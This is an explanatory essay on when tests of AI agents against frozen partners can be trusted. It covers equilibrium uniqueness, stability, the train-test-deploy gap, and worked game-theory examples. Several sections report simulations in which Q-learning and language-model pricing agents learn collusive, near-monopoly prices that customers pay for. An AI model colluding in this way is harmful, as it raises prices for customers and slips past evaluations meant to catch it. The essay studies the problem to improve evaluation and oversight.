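# Equilibrium uniqueness and stability as conditions for trusting tests against frozen partners

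## What a frozen-partner test measures and what it misses

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Many agents now work in settings where their results also depend on what others do. For example, how much a hotel's pricing program earns depends on what the hotel across the street charges. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, gives each participant a *payoff*, a number that measures how well things turn out for it given everyone's choices. A *partner* is any other agent whose behaviour affects the tested agent's results, including rivals such as the hotel across the street.

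Developers often run a *frozen-partner test* before releasing an agent. The evaluator fixes the policies of the other agents and then scores the tested agent against them. A policy is a rule that links what an agent observes to what it does, so a frozen partner can still react to the tested agent, but it does not learn. For example, a chess program with a fixed policy answers different openings with different moves, but it plays the hundredth game by the same rule as the first.

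After release, partners may well learn, and their owners may well retrain them. Whether the score against frozen partners is still a fair guide after these changes depends on the game and on how the partners adapt.

### Why evaluators freeze partners

One reason to use frozen partners is that tests with people are slow, and no two groups of people behave alike. The main protocol in *Moving Out* (2025), a test of physical collaboration between people and AI, needs new human participants for every run, which makes results hard to reproduce. The paper's substitute splits recorded human demonstrations into two groups, trains one model on each group, and has the two models work together. Each model is paired with a partner trained on different demonstrations, so its partner's behaviour is new to it, and anyone can repeat the test.

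In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a standard test suite from frozen partners. They trained "background populations" of agents in advance, used them only for testing, and placed them in a range of game worlds to create more than 80 scenarios. Designing that many tests by hand would have taken far more labour. Every algorithm meets the same populations, so researchers can compare scores directly.

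In their formalism, fixing the policies of all but m of a game's N players leaves a smaller game among those m players, with the fixed players' behaviour averaged into the rules. When m = 1, the tested agent faces an ordinary optimisation problem, and its best policy no longer depends on anyone else's decisions.

Frozen partners also make it easier to see where an improvement came from. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, studied language-model agents that revise their own written strategies in auctions and in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce. If opponents revise at the same time, a good revision can score badly because the opponents improved too. The researchers therefore tested the old and new versions against the same saved opponents with the same random events. If X and Y are the two payoffs,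 the estimated difference over m independent pairs has variance [Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)]/m, and the last term removes noise that both versions share. In the Cournot test, agents that accepted only revisions passing this comparison finished at a distance of 0.065 from equilibrium, compared with 0.077 for a baseline.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) also tests its agent with fixed partners. Every 100 training episodes, the agent plays the same 50 random seeds with matched partners. The researchers chose 50 after checking how many seeds they needed to tell typical improvements from luck. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) specified background strategies, such as stubbornness and conditional cooperation, for a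 contest between language-model agents so that they could attribute a result to the agent under test.

A frozen-partner test measures how well an agent does with particular partners, and the score can change a good deal with different ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on simulated retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

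Better simulators could shrink that error, but they would not remove the one that matters here, which is that partners may change their behavior after meeting the new agent. Even a perfect copy of every partner as it behaves today would not show those changes if it were frozen. Leibo and colleagues noted in 2021 that a policy that works against fixed co-players could become useless if the co-players change.

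### Equilibrium, adaptation and stability

A *strategy* is what an agent chooses, such as a price, a quantity or a whole policy. An agent's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff while the others' strategies stay fixed. When every agent plays a best response to the others, their joint choice is a *Nash equilibrium*, or *equilibrium* for short, and no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

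An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and a game can have several. For example, if all other drivers keep left, keeping left is best for you, and if they all keep right, keeping right is best.

A frozen-partner test checks only part of the definition of equilibrium. The evaluator can find out whether the tested agent plays a best response to the frozen partners, but not whether the partners play best responses to the agent, because they can't change their strategies during the test.

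An *adaptation rule* describes how agents change their strategies over time. They might switch to a best response every round, take small steps in whichever direction raises their payoff (gradient steps), or stay unchanged for three months until their owners retrain them on recent data. An equilibrium is *stable* under a given rule if agents who follow that rule return to it after a small disturbance. An unstable equilibrium is like a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl, which stays at rest until a nudge makes it roll off. Stability depends on the rule as well as the equilibrium, since agents that overreact can overshoot an equilibrium that more cautious agents would settle into.

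The *basin of attraction* of an outcome is the set of starting points from which a given adaptation rule leads to that outcome. If a game has several stable equilibria, each has its own basin, and a push from one basin into another changes where the group ends up.

### What deployment changes

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployment itself changes the behaviour that developers tested an agent against. It is a position paper from ICML, a machine-learning conference, and it supports its call for a change of research direction with formal definitions, earlier studies and invented scenarios.

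In their opening scenario, three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Tables end up empty in restaurants that are officially full, even though each system does well by its own objective. The general claim is that people, institutions and other algorithms respond to a capable agent, and that their responses change the environment the agent was built for.

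To state this precisely, let π be the agent's policy and let P be the probabilities with which one situation follows another after a given action. P includes the behaviour of everyone else. Developers train and test under some historical P. Once π is in use the others respond to it, and P becomes P_π, which depends on the policy. If J_train(π) is the agent's expected total reward under P, with later rewards discounted, and J_deploy(π) is the same quantity under P_π, then the *train-test-deploy gap* is

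Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π).

A frozen-partner score is a J_train in this sense, because the frozen partners are part of P.

The gap includes only changes that would not have happened without the agent's deployment, so it is narrower than the familiar worry about stale benchmarks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other agents and, six months later, faces dozens of them with adapted strategies. Some of those newcomers would have arrived anyway, and their arrival is not part of the gap.

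Trivedi and colleagues add a stronger claim, that optimisation can be self-undermining: changes that raise the score in training can lower it in deployment. Write θ for an adjustable parameter of the agent's policy and π_j for the policy of partner j. By the chain rule,

dJ_deploy/dθ = ∂J_deploy/∂θ + Σ_j (∂J_deploy/∂π_j) · (dπ_j/dθ).

The first term on the right is the effect of a better policy with the partners held fixed, and the sum is the effect of their responses. Freezing the partners sets every dπ_j/dθ to zero, so a frozen test measures only the first term. If the partners' responses hurt the agent enough, the sum outweighs the first term and the total is negative.

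Trivedi and colleagues assume that responses harm the agent and that they are strong, and their conclusion follows almost immediately from these two assumptions. They show that a better test score can go with worse results in deployment, but not how often this happens. They allow that the gap may stay small for weakly capable systems.

Developers could model the partners' responses and build them into the test. Trivedi and colleagues object that a new deployment creates situations with no past data, that partners may respond to the prediction itself, and that the combinations of behaviour soon become too many to model. Their argument is persuasive for an open market with thousands of participants, but much less so for a small game with known payoffs, where developers can work out the responses on paper.

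A second difficulty would exist even if partners never changed. Developers usually train or select an agent on a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for the *true objective*, the outcome the overseer wants. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, simulate two hotels and score one of them on revenue per available room. The true objective is disciplined pricing, but the revenue figure does not show whether a hotel earned its money by holding its rates or by undercutting. Agents that learned from revenue alone charged average rates of 122 to 128, against 132 to 138 for the competitor. They also earned less than agents that had learned the competitor's pricing pattern, so they did worse on both the proxy and the true objective. The competitor follows a fixed rule, so Zhu and Chang describe the task as a single-agent problem. They state that their frozen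 results do not prove safety when both hotels learn.

### Two agents and a shared service

An invented example brings the two difficulties together. Two agents use a shared service, say a server. Agent 1 chooses a level of use x1 between 0 and 1, and agent 2 chooses x2 in the same range. With i for either agent and j for the other, agent i's payoff is

x_i − x_i²/2 − b·x_i·x_j.

The first term is the benefit of using the service, the second is a cost that grows with the agent's own use, and the third is a congestion cost that depends on both players' use and scales with b. *Equilibria and Systemic Risk in Saturated Networks* (2019) studies the version with many players on a network, where a negative cross term like this one makes the players' actions "strategic substitutes", meaning that more use by one makes use less worthwhile for its neighbour.

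The proxy objective is agent 1's payoff. The true objective is the smaller of x1 and x2, because the overseer wants both agents to get a decent share.

Agent i's payoff changes with its own use at the rate 1 − x_i − b·x_j. Setting this to zero gives the best response, x_i = 1 − b·x_j, or zero use if that number is negative. In a symmetric equilibrium both agents choose the same level x*, so x* = 1 − b·x*, which gives x* = 1/(1 + b). Each agent's payoff is then x*²/2.

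Now run a frozen-partner test with agent 2 fixed at x*. Since 1 − b·x* equals x*, agent 1's payoff simplifies to

x*²/2 − (x1 − x*)²/2.

This function has a single smooth peak at x1 = x*. The number b affects only the position and height of the peak, so missing the best choice by 0.1 lowers the proxy by 0.005 whether congestion is mild or severe. The true objective, the smaller of x1 and x*, also reaches its maximum at x1 = x*, so the proxy seems to be a good substitute for it.

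| | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium, each agent's use | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| Payoff to each agent | 0.222 | 0.08 |
| Agent 1's best choice against the frozen partner | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| True objective at that choice | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| Agents return after a small disturbance | yes | no |

An evaluator can fill in every row except the last from the frozen test. The lower payoff in the right-hand column is not a warning sign, because a more congested service should give a lower payoff.

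The last row comes from letting agent 2 respond. If agent 1 raises its use by a small amount d, agent 2's best response falls by b·d, and agent 1's best response to that is b²·d above its starting level. With b = 0.5, b²·d is a quarter of the original disturbance, and the agents settle back to 2/3. *Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks* (2011) gives a condition for uniqueness that reduces to b < 1 for two agents, so 2/3 is the only equilibrium of that game. With b = 1.5, b²·d is 2.25 times the original disturbance, and the agents move away from 0.4 towards an outcome in which one of them takes the whole service.

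It is instructive to compute the train-test-deploy gap here, because the result is odd. With both agents at exactly 0.4 the gap is zero, as it is at 2/3 in the milder game. Suppose instead that b = 1.5 and agent 1 comes out of training at 0.45, a trifling error. Against the frozen partner it earns 0.079. A partner free to respond cuts its use to 0.325, and agent 1's payoff goes up to 0.129. The gap is about −0.05: by the proxy, deployment went better than the test. Meanwhile the true objective has dropped from 0.4 to 0.325. (With b = 0.5 an error of the same size also gives a negative gap, of about −0.009, which disappears as the two agents return to 2/3.)

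The self-undermining result assumes that partners' responses hurt the tested agent. That assumption fails in this game, but welfare still falls. What Trivedi and colleagues call equilibrium selection risk fits this case better. It is the loss of welfare when a deployment shifts a group from the basin of one equilibrium into that of another. An overseer who watches only the tested agent's payoff after release would miss that loss, because the payoff is rising.

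To interpret the score from a frozen-partner test, an evaluator therefore also needs to know whether there is only one equilibrium, whether the agents return to it under the adaptation rule they will actually follow, and how far from it the test was run. That distance matters even in the well-behaved game, where b = 0.5. If the partner is frozen at 0.5 instead of 2/3, agent 1 does best at 0.75 and earns 0.281, about a quarter more than the 0.222 it will get once both have adapted. Slow adaptation only extends the time for which the test result can be trusted. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies a player who practises against an opponent that learns. In that setting, a win probability that starts Δ above the target and falls by at most λ per game stays at or above the target for Δ/λ games, so halving λ only doubles that number.

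## Which game to check: single actions or whole policies

Uniqueness and stability are properties of a game, and a deployment has no game specified in advance. In the shared server example, each agent picked one number and a formula gave the payoffs. Someone judging a hotel's pricing program must first decide what the game is.

Choosing the game to check means deciding who adapts, what each of them can change, and what each observes and remembers. Perhaps only the hotel across the street adapts, or perhaps the booking site also changes its rankings. That hotel may be free to change tonight's price, its whole pricing rule, or its software vendor. It may see only its own bookings, or also its neighbour's prices for the past year. Each answer gives a different set of strategies, and so different best responses and equilibria, even though the rooms and guests stay the same.

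Treating a single action as the strategy makes the game small enough to solve, and it is correct if the partners have no memory of earlier rounds. If they react to the past, however, a strategy is a whole policy, and a game that had one equilibrium may have a great many.

### The same payoffs, once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) uses payoffs of −1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and 0 for a lone defector, which leaves the other player with −3. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once.

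Now suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, with no known last round. A payoff one round later is worth δ times as much to them as the same payoff now, where the *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1. One policy they could follow is "cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever", known as a grim trigger. Two players who follow it get −1 in every round, worth −1/(1 − δ) in total. A player who breaks it gets 0 now and −2 in every later round, worth −2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.95 the two totals are −20 and −38, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

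Defecting in every round, whatever happens, is still an equilibrium, with a total of −40. There are others between constant defection and constant cooperation. One family of policies cooperates in every k-th round, defects in the rest, and switches to permanent defection after any departure from that schedule. A player who is due to cooperate can stick to the schedule, which is worth 1/(1 − δ^k) more than permanent defection, or defect now, which is worth 2 more. The schedule therefore holds whenever δ^k ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.95 that is true of every k from 1 to 13, which gives thirteen equilibria from this family of policies alone.

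The *folk theorem* generalises this. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can (−2 in the dilemma). For any combination of average payoffs that some pattern of joint actions could produce and that gives each player more than its minmax payoff, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs if δ is close enough to 1. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) say less formally, in their survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs. In the supporting policies, which resemble the grim trigger, everyone follows the pattern, and if a player deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff.

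For patient agents with memory, a check for a unique equilibrium will usually fail. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, or whether they will reach one. It also requires that the game have no known last round. If both players of the dilemma know which round is the last, they will defect in it, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start. An evaluator should therefore record whether the agents know when their interaction will end.

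Simple learning programs can find the cooperative equilibria. Grondin and colleagues trained two such programs on the dilemma with δ = 0.95, and both learned to cooperate, but only after a long and inefficient period of trial and error.

### A simulated duopoly

Pricing is the best-studied case with more realistic payoffs. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products at a unit cost of 1 and set their prices simultaneously in each round. If the prices are p1 and p2, firm 1 sells

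q1 = e^(4(2 − p1)) / [e^(4(2 − p1)) + e^(4(2 − p2)) + 1]

and earns (p1 − 1)·q1. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. The one-round equilibrium price is about 1.473, and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is about 1.925 (both figures are from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*). Putting these prices into the formula gives each firm a profit of 0.223 per round at the equilibrium and 0.338 at the monopoly price.

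An evaluator who analyzed the one-round game would find no problem. Near the equilibrium, the demand formula implies that when one firm changes its price, its rival's best response moves by about 0.42 times as much. After both firms have responded, less than a fifth of the original disturbance remains. By the same reasoning as in the shared server example, the firms should return to a price of 1.473.

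Calvano and colleagues let each firm price by *Q-learning*, a method that builds up a table of estimates by trial and error. For every state s and price p, the table holds an estimate Q(s, p) of the long-run profit from charging p in that state. The state is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 allowed prices there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates one entry:

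Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, p) + α·[profit + δ·max Q(s′, p′)],

where s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the next price p′, α is a learning rate and δ is 0.95. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry and sometimes a random one, less and less often as time passes. Each session ran until neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds.

The researchers measured the outcome by *profit gain*, which is 0% at the one-round equilibrium and 100% at the monopoly. It was between 70% and 90% across all their learning settings, and 85% in the one they studied most closely. When both programs settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78.

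Whether an evaluator freezes the rival's price or its policy makes a large difference here. Against a rival that always charges 1.78, a firm does best at about 1.61 and earns 0.355 a round instead of 0.323. With the price frozen, a program that stays at 1.78 therefore appears to give up about a tenth of its possible profit. The rival's actual policy, however, reacts to price cuts. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut for a single round, the other cut its price in the next round, and in most cases prices were back at the old level after five to seven rounds. The undercutting program lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. In about half of the sessions, each program's final policy was a best response to the other's along the path they played, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that better-planned deviations are profitable.

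The repeated game can support such prices in theory. Suppose that both firms charge the monopoly price and would return to 1.473 for ever after any undercutting. The best undercutting price is about 1.66, which earns 0.412 once. Staying at the monopoly price is at least as good if

δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39,

which agrees with the threshold of about 40% that Calvano and colleagues give. With δ at 0.95 the condition holds easily. A memory of one round need not rule out such equilibria either: Calvano and colleagues point to versions of the folk theorem for players with short memories, and suggest that a rich set of possible prices can make up for a short record of them.

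They also changed the game without changing the market. When they lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the gaps between allowed prices could account for about 12 percentage points of that. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned only slightly more than those gaps would produce. Demand, costs and the learning method stayed the same, so an evaluator who knew only those could not have told the two outcomes apart in advance.

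High prices can also have causes other than memory. Bichler and colleagues report that Lambin obtained them from a version of Q-learning with no state, and that Hansen and co-authors obtained them from programs whose price experiments had become correlated. In such cases the adaptation rule explains the prices, so an evaluator who has the right game and has counted its equilibria correctly could still be surprised by them.

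Evidence from real markets is thinner. Bichler and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by 28% in local duopolies once both stations had adopted pricing software, but did not change in local monopolies. Grondin and colleagues object that such studies cannot separate collusion from the effect of a better pricing model. The unchanged monopoly margins count somewhat against that explanation, since a better model should have helped monopolists too.

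### Partners from another training run

A developer who trains a pricing program in simulation will release it among programs that learned elsewhere. Calvano and colleagues imitated this by splitting up their trained pairs and matching each program with one from a different session. They left learning on but stopped the random price experiments. The average profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. The new pairs settled at a somewhat lower profit than the original pairs, in less than a tenth of the original training time.

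Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) ran the frozen version of this test in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They used almost the same market, with 20 allowed prices and eight levels of cost, and measured outcomes with a *collusion index* on the same scale as the profit gain. Pairs that had trained together scored between 0.70 and 0.87. They then fixed the policies and paired programs from training runs that differed only in random seed. On average the new pairs played the one-round equilibrium, and they did not recover however long they ran. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the index was 72% lower on average than in training.

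The high price that a pair of pricing programs settles on depends on how each program reacts to every other price, and those reactions vary from run to run. Eschenbaum and colleagues show two pairs that settled on the same high price. One pair returned to it from any starting point, while the other could get stuck at other prices. A new pair made from one program of each had several possible resting points, none of which was the old price.

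With learning switched back on, average profits in the new pairs rose above the one-round level almost at once, and the collusion index eventually became fairly high again. Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt that firms could wait that long, since the programs needed over two million rounds on average in training.

Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each program see only its own last price, not its rival's. High prices appeared in training only at some cost levels, mainly the higher ones, but they carried over to new partners almost unchanged. This is not very surprising, because a frozen policy that looks only at its own last price produces the same sequence of prices whoever the partner is. It would also fail to react to a rival that undercut it. When they let these programs keep learning, the collusion index was lower than with the policies frozen.

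| How the trained programs were tested | Resulting prices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| With the training partner | High | Calvano and colleagues |
| With a new partner, policies frozen | One-round equilibrium on average | Eschenbaum and colleagues |
| With a new partner, learning on | Low at first, then high again | Calvano and colleagues |
| With a new partner, policies frozen, each seeing only its own last price | About as high as in training | Eschenbaum and colleagues |

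A competition authority's true objective is low prices for customers. In a frozen test with new partners, these programs would look harmless, which might be right for the first weeks after release. But the test would be weak evidence about prices a year later if the programs keep learning. A frozen test with the training partner would instead mislead the authority about the first weeks, because it shows prices that the program could not at first achieve with anyone else.

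### Choosing a program as a move in the game

In these experiments, the researchers chose the learning method and gave both firms the same one. A real firm chooses its own and will replace a program that loses money. In that larger game, a strategy consists of a starting policy and a rule for adapting it. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked whether firms that choose these strategies well would still end up with high prices, and whether this would happen fast enough to matter.

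They ran 500 training sessions in the same kind of market, producing 1,000 Q-learning policies. They sorted these by how well a policy did with its training partner and how well it held up against an opponent that plays a best response to it. "Colluding" policies did well with their partners but were easy to exploit, "robust colluding" policies did well on both measures, and "less colluding" policies achieved little with their partners. They then combined these groups and a set of random starting policies with learning rates of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, which gave ten options that seemed worth keeping.

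Luo and colleagues then drew policies from each group and played the options against one another for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if prices change every fifteen minutes, as they do in Amazon's pricing tool. They repeated this for 40 draws of policies, with 100 runs per draw. They treated the resulting ten-by-ten table of average payoffs as a game and searched it for equilibria.

With equal costs of 1, they found an equilibrium in which both firms deploy a colluding policy with the fastest learning rate, and the collusion index was about 70%. In another, firms pick at random among several colluding and robust colluding options, and the index was about 50%. So even this game has more than one equilibrium, and customers pay different prices in each. These levels after three months are a stronger warning than the recovery that Calvano and colleagues observed, which took tens of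 thousands of rounds, or possibly more than a year at fifteen minutes a round.

When one firm has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0.8, the lower-cost firm now does best with a less collusive policy that hardly learns, and high prices do not last. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of about 76% with an even larger difference in costs, but their two firms used identical learning settings. Grondin and colleagues likewise found it hard to get high profits for every firm when the settings differed. Some of the collusion in the earlier simulations therefore seems to come from assuming identical learning settings, which competing firms would have no particular reason to use.

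Luo and colleagues also tested agents built on GPT5-mini, a language model. Each option consisted of a written instruction and a record of earlier play. With six options, four price levels and 50 rounds, they found two equilibria in which both firms use the same option, both with payoffs close to the monopoly level. The agent with no instruction and no record mostly charged the competitive price. An agent with a record of play against a partner that copied its opponent's last move could rebuild cooperation after long spells of competition. These results are rougher than those for Q-learning because the margins of error are wide and the set of prices is very coarse. They still suggest that an evaluator should count an agent's stored history as part of its strategy.

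An equilibrium of such a table is an equilibrium only among the options in it. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, Q-learning from a random start did badly against most of their trained Q-learning policies. But it became part of the equilibria they found when they entered it among programs of a different type, called UCB, which give extra weight to prices they have seldom tried. An evaluator who builds a table like this should ask which missing programs a competitor could buy.

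### Behaviour and network weights

If the agents are neural networks, training changes their strategies indirectly, by adjusting the *weights*, the internal numbers that together produce a network's behaviour. The usual conditions for uniqueness and stability, such as Rosen's diagonal strict concavity, concern how payoffs change with strategies. Even if the evaluator has settled on the right strategies, a payoff can be concave in them, meaning that its graph never bends upward, without being concave in the weights.

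The shared server example shows this with a single weight. Let agent 1's use be x1 = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), an S-shaped function of the weight θ that stays between 0 and 1. With b = 0.5 and the partner fixed at 2/3, agent 1's payoff is (2/3)·x1 − x1²/2, which is concave in x1. As a function of θ, the same payoff is convex wherever x1 is below about 0.26 or above about 0.85. It still has only one peak, but it is nearly flat far from that peak. At x1 = 0.01, the payoff rises at a rate of 0.66 with x1 but only 0.0065 with θ. An agent that starts there and takes gradient steps in θ will barely move for a long time, and an observer could easily mistake this for an equilibrium.

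The distortion changes only the speed of learning when each agent has one weight, but it can also change the direction when agents have many. If x is an agent's behaviour, v is the slope of its payoff with respect to x, and J is the matrix of rates at which each part of x changes with each weight, then a small gradient step on the weights moves x along JJᵀv, not along v. The matrix JJᵀ stretches some directions more than others and can mix the parts of the agent's behaviour, so a proof that agents approach equilibrium by moving along v no longer applies.

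Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, looked for conditions under which the good properties of the behavioural game survive. They start from *monotone games*. If v(x) now lists every agent's payoff slope with respect to its own strategy at the joint strategy x, a game is monotone when

(v(x) − v(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0

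for all joint strategies x and y. It is strictly monotone when the left side is negative whenever x and y differ, and a strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium. Sakos and colleagues assume that such a game lies hidden behind the networks: each agent's weights determine its own behaviour, and payoffs depend on the weights only through behaviour. The map from weights to behaviour must be smooth, and it must be able to get as close as one likes to every allowed strategy. From any setting of the weights, small changes must also be able to move behaviour in every direction.

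Under these assumptions, an evaluator can check uniqueness in terms of behaviour. The slope of an agent's payoff with respect to its weights is Jᵀv. If the weights can move behaviour in every direction, Jᵀv is zero only where v is zero, so training does not come to rest where a small change in behaviour would still raise the agent's payoff. Many settings of the weights may produce the same behaviour, but they count as one equilibrium here. If the last assumption fails, training can stall where an agent could still do better.

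To guarantee convergence, Sakos and colleagues replace the ordinary gradient step with one that cancels the distortion, so that behaviour moves along v again. Half the squared distance from an equilibrium x* then changes at the rate v(x)·(x − x*). No agent can gain by leaving x*, so v(x*)·(x − x*) ≤ 0, and adding the monotonicity inequality gives v(x)·(x − x*) ≤ 0. The distance therefore never grows, and in a strictly monotone game it shrinks to zero. This argument covers continuous movement, but they also prove convergence for discrete steps with noisy gradients. In rock-paper-scissors, two small networks trained this way both found the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time.

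The guarantee holds only for this special update, which partners' owners are unlikely to use. Results for ordinary gradient steps are weaker. Sakos and colleagues cite earlier work in which such steps failed to converge even though the hidden game had a very simple form. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Unless the hidden game is strictly curved for at least one player, the paper's results establish only Lyapunov stability, meaning that agents that start close to the equilibrium stay close to it but need not return to it. The starting weights also have to meet a safety condition. An evaluator who has checked the behavioural game should therefore still ask how the partners will train.

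Agents with memory raise a further problem. Eschenbaum and colleagues describe their pricing simulation as a kind of *Markov game*, in which the agents' joint actions determine both their payoffs and the next state. In such games, the payoff often isn't concave in the policy itself, even without a network. For example, if an agent earns 1 only by taking a certain action in two successive states, and its policy takes that action with probability p in the first state and q in the second, its expected payoff is p·q. This is 0 when both probabilities are 0 and 1 when both are 1. When both are 0.5, it is only 0.25, whereas a concave payoff would be at least 0.5.

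With a lone agent, we can avoid this problem if we describe its behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state. Its payoff is then a weighted sum of those frequencies. When partners adapt too, how often the agent reaches a given state also depends on their policies, so its own policy parameters no longer determine its frequencies. This breaks the assumption that Sakos and colleagues need.

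The repeated pricing game has many equilibria, but a strictly monotone game has at most one, so no redescription that keeps those equilibria distinct can make the game strictly monotone. Even for pricing without memory, Bichler and colleagues write that little is known about which models of price competition guarantee that learning agents converge to an equilibrium.

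## Checking that there is only one equilibrium

Once the evaluator has defined the strategies and can write down, or at least simulate, each agent's payoff, a search may find one equilibrium. It can't rule out others, because nobody can try every combination of prices or quantities. Some conditions on the slopes of the payoffs rule out a second equilibrium without a search.

### From concave games to strongly monotone games

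A game is *concave* if every agent's payoff is continuous, and concave in the agent's own strategy whatever the others do. Each agent's set of strategies must also be closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two allowed strategies is also allowed. Rosen (1965) proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* that such a game has at least one equilibrium.

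A concave game may have more than one equilibrium. The shared server example is concave for every value of b, because b affects only how an agent's payoff depends on its partner. With b = 1.5 it has three equilibria: one where both agents use 0.4, and two where one agent uses 1 and the other uses nothing.

Monotone games satisfy a stronger condition, the inequality (v(x) − v(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0 from the previous section, where v lists the agents' payoff slopes. When x and y differ only in agent 1's strategy, the inequality requires only that agent 1's slope not rise as its strategy rises, which is concavity. When several strategies differ, the sum also includes the agents' effects on one another's slopes, and the agents' own payoffs must curve enough to keep the sum from being positive. With strategy sets of the kind just described, every monotone game is therefore concave, but many concave games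 are not monotone.

Even a monotone game can have many equilibria. If b = 1 in the shared server example, both agents' slopes equal 1 − x1 − x2. If d1 and d2 are the differences between the two joint strategies, the left side of the inequality is −(d1 + d2)². This is never positive, so the game is monotone, but every pair of uses that adds to 1 is an equilibrium. The overseer's true objective, the smaller of the two uses, is 0.5 in one of these equilibria and 0 in another.

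Rosen's condition for exactly one equilibrium, *diagonal strict concavity*, makes the inequality strict and allows the agents to count unequally. It requires positive numbers r_i, one for each agent, such that

Σ_i r_i (v_i(x) − v_i(y))·(x_i − y_i) < 0

whenever x and y differ. A game is *strongly monotone* with constant μ > 0 if the unweighted sum is at most −μ times the squared distance between x and y. The constant μ also limits how far a frozen-partner result can be off, which a later section covers.

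| Condition on a game with closed, bounded, convex strategy sets | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Concave | At least one |
| Monotone | At least one; any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium |
| Diagonal strict concavity | Exactly one |
| Strongly monotone | Exactly one |

A strongly monotone game is monotone and satisfies diagonal strict concavity with all weights equal to 1. A game that satisfies diagonal strict concavity only with unequal weights might not be monotone.

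A game can be monotone even if an agent's best response falls when the others do more. The shared server game with b = 0.5 is an example, since each agent's best response is 1 − 0.5·x_j. *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists "stable", "contractive" and "negative semidefinite" as other names for the same class. The name "stable" can mislead, because whether agents return to an equilibrium also depends on their adaptation rule. Papers in which agents minimise costs write the inequality with ≥ instead of ≤, so an evaluator who copies a formula should check which convention it follows.

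### Why a second equilibrium is impossible

The proof needs only the fact that no agent can gain by leaving an equilibrium. Suppose x and y are different equilibria of a game that satisfies diagonal strict concavity.

At x, agent i cannot gain by moving a little way from x_i towards y_i, so its payoff must not slope upwards in that direction:

v_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≤ 0.

At y, it cannot gain by moving towards x_i:

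v_i(y)·(x_i − y_i) ≤ 0.

Adding the two lines and changing the sign gives

(v_i(x) − v_i(y))·(x_i − y_i) ≥ 0.

This holds for every agent, so the sum over agents, weighted by the positive r_i, is also at least zero. But diagonal strict concavity makes this sum negative whenever x and y differ, so x and y must be the same equilibrium.

The argument assumes that agent i may switch to y_i while the others stay put, and a shared limit can break that assumption. Take the shared server with b = 0, so that neither agent's use affects the other's payoff. Each agent's slope is 1 − x_i, diagonal strict concavity holds, and the only equilibrium is full use by both. Now suppose that the payoff slopes stay the same but the server cannot carry a total above 1. Each agent will take whatever capacity the other leaves unused, so every split of the full capacity is an equilibrium.

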